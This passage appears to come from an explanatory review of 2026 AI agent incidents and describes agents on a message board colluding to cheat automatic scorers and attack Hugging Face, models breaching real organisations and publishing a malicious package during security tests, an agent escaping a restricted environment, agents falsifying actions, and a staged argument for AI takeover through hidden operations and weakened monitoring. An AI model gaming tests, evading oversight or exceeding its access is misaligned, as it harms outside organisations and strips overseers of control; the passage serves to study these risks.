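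Role-play may have helped the attack spread. An agent that found the board read thousands of messages in which others like it cheated and handed out assignments, much as Rodríguez Salgado's models read a record of misconduct. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Their decisions weren't independent, because the agents were reading one another's messages. The forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* also describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

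Some of the evidence about motives is second-hand. The investigators had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One reader of the forum copy argues that investigators should have full access and editorial independence, as they do after air accidents.

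### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The agents at OpenAI found their own way out of a restricted environment, but Anthropic's did not have to because, according to Scientific American, the tests were accidentally connected to the internet. Meta later disclosed a similar error, after which one of its models exploited a weakness at another company.

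A badly configured test seems enough to explain much of this. The models' task was to attack computers, and the evaluators failed to ensure that the models could reach only the evaluators' own machines. This explanation doesn't require the models to have wanted to harm the three organisations. They may also have been playing attackers in what they took for an exercise.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the failure common to these incidents was a lack of monitoring. Monitoring, like limits on access, helps whatever the cause of the misbehaviour.

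### From incidents to catastrophe

Hugging Face suffered a serious intrusion, but nobody can say with confidence whether the agents wanted anything beyond passing a test. The incident is strong evidence that a system can do real harm without a settled agenda of its own. It is harder to infer anything from it about much larger disasters.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident brings them closer. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares it with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or looked up answers. She considers it more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

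1. In six months, misbehaviour grew from single agents taking shortcuts to more than 1,000 agents working together on long projects.
2. Another increase of this size could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and they will probably be able to do so within about six months.
3. Those agents could bring newer models into the operation and weaken the company's monitoring.
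4. As the company hands over more of its work, the agents could come to control it, at a time when governments and armies may depend on its systems.

The second step needs the most support. Two data points don't establish a trend, and the earlier one includes only the cases people happened to know about. The step also requires a change in what the agents are trying to do. The agents in July tried to fool an automatic scorer, and Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from people. A commenter suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description of a system that is simply trying very hard to complete its task.

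If the commenter is right, the agents' purpose gives them no reason to take over a company once the test is finished. This is only partly reassuring, because the board allowed projects to continue after the agents that started them had stopped, and a company that is always testing its models gives them an ongoing reason to study the scorer. Even the modest goal of controlling the scorer could lead an agent to seek a good deal of power over the company's computers.

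Small tests can't settle whether this will happen. If an agent did something catastrophic in one of every 100,000 runs, a test with 122 runs would find nothing 99.9% of the time, while a company that did a million runs could expect ten catastrophes. The rates in AISI's test also can't simply be applied to ordinary use, because AISI switched off filters that the public versions of these models have. AISI says it doesn't yet know how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

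The defences that worked in July may also fail against a more capable agent. A volunteer stopped the malicious code by refusing to approve it, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. Kutasov and colleagues, whose newer models pass the blackmail test every time, say their methods can't yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own.
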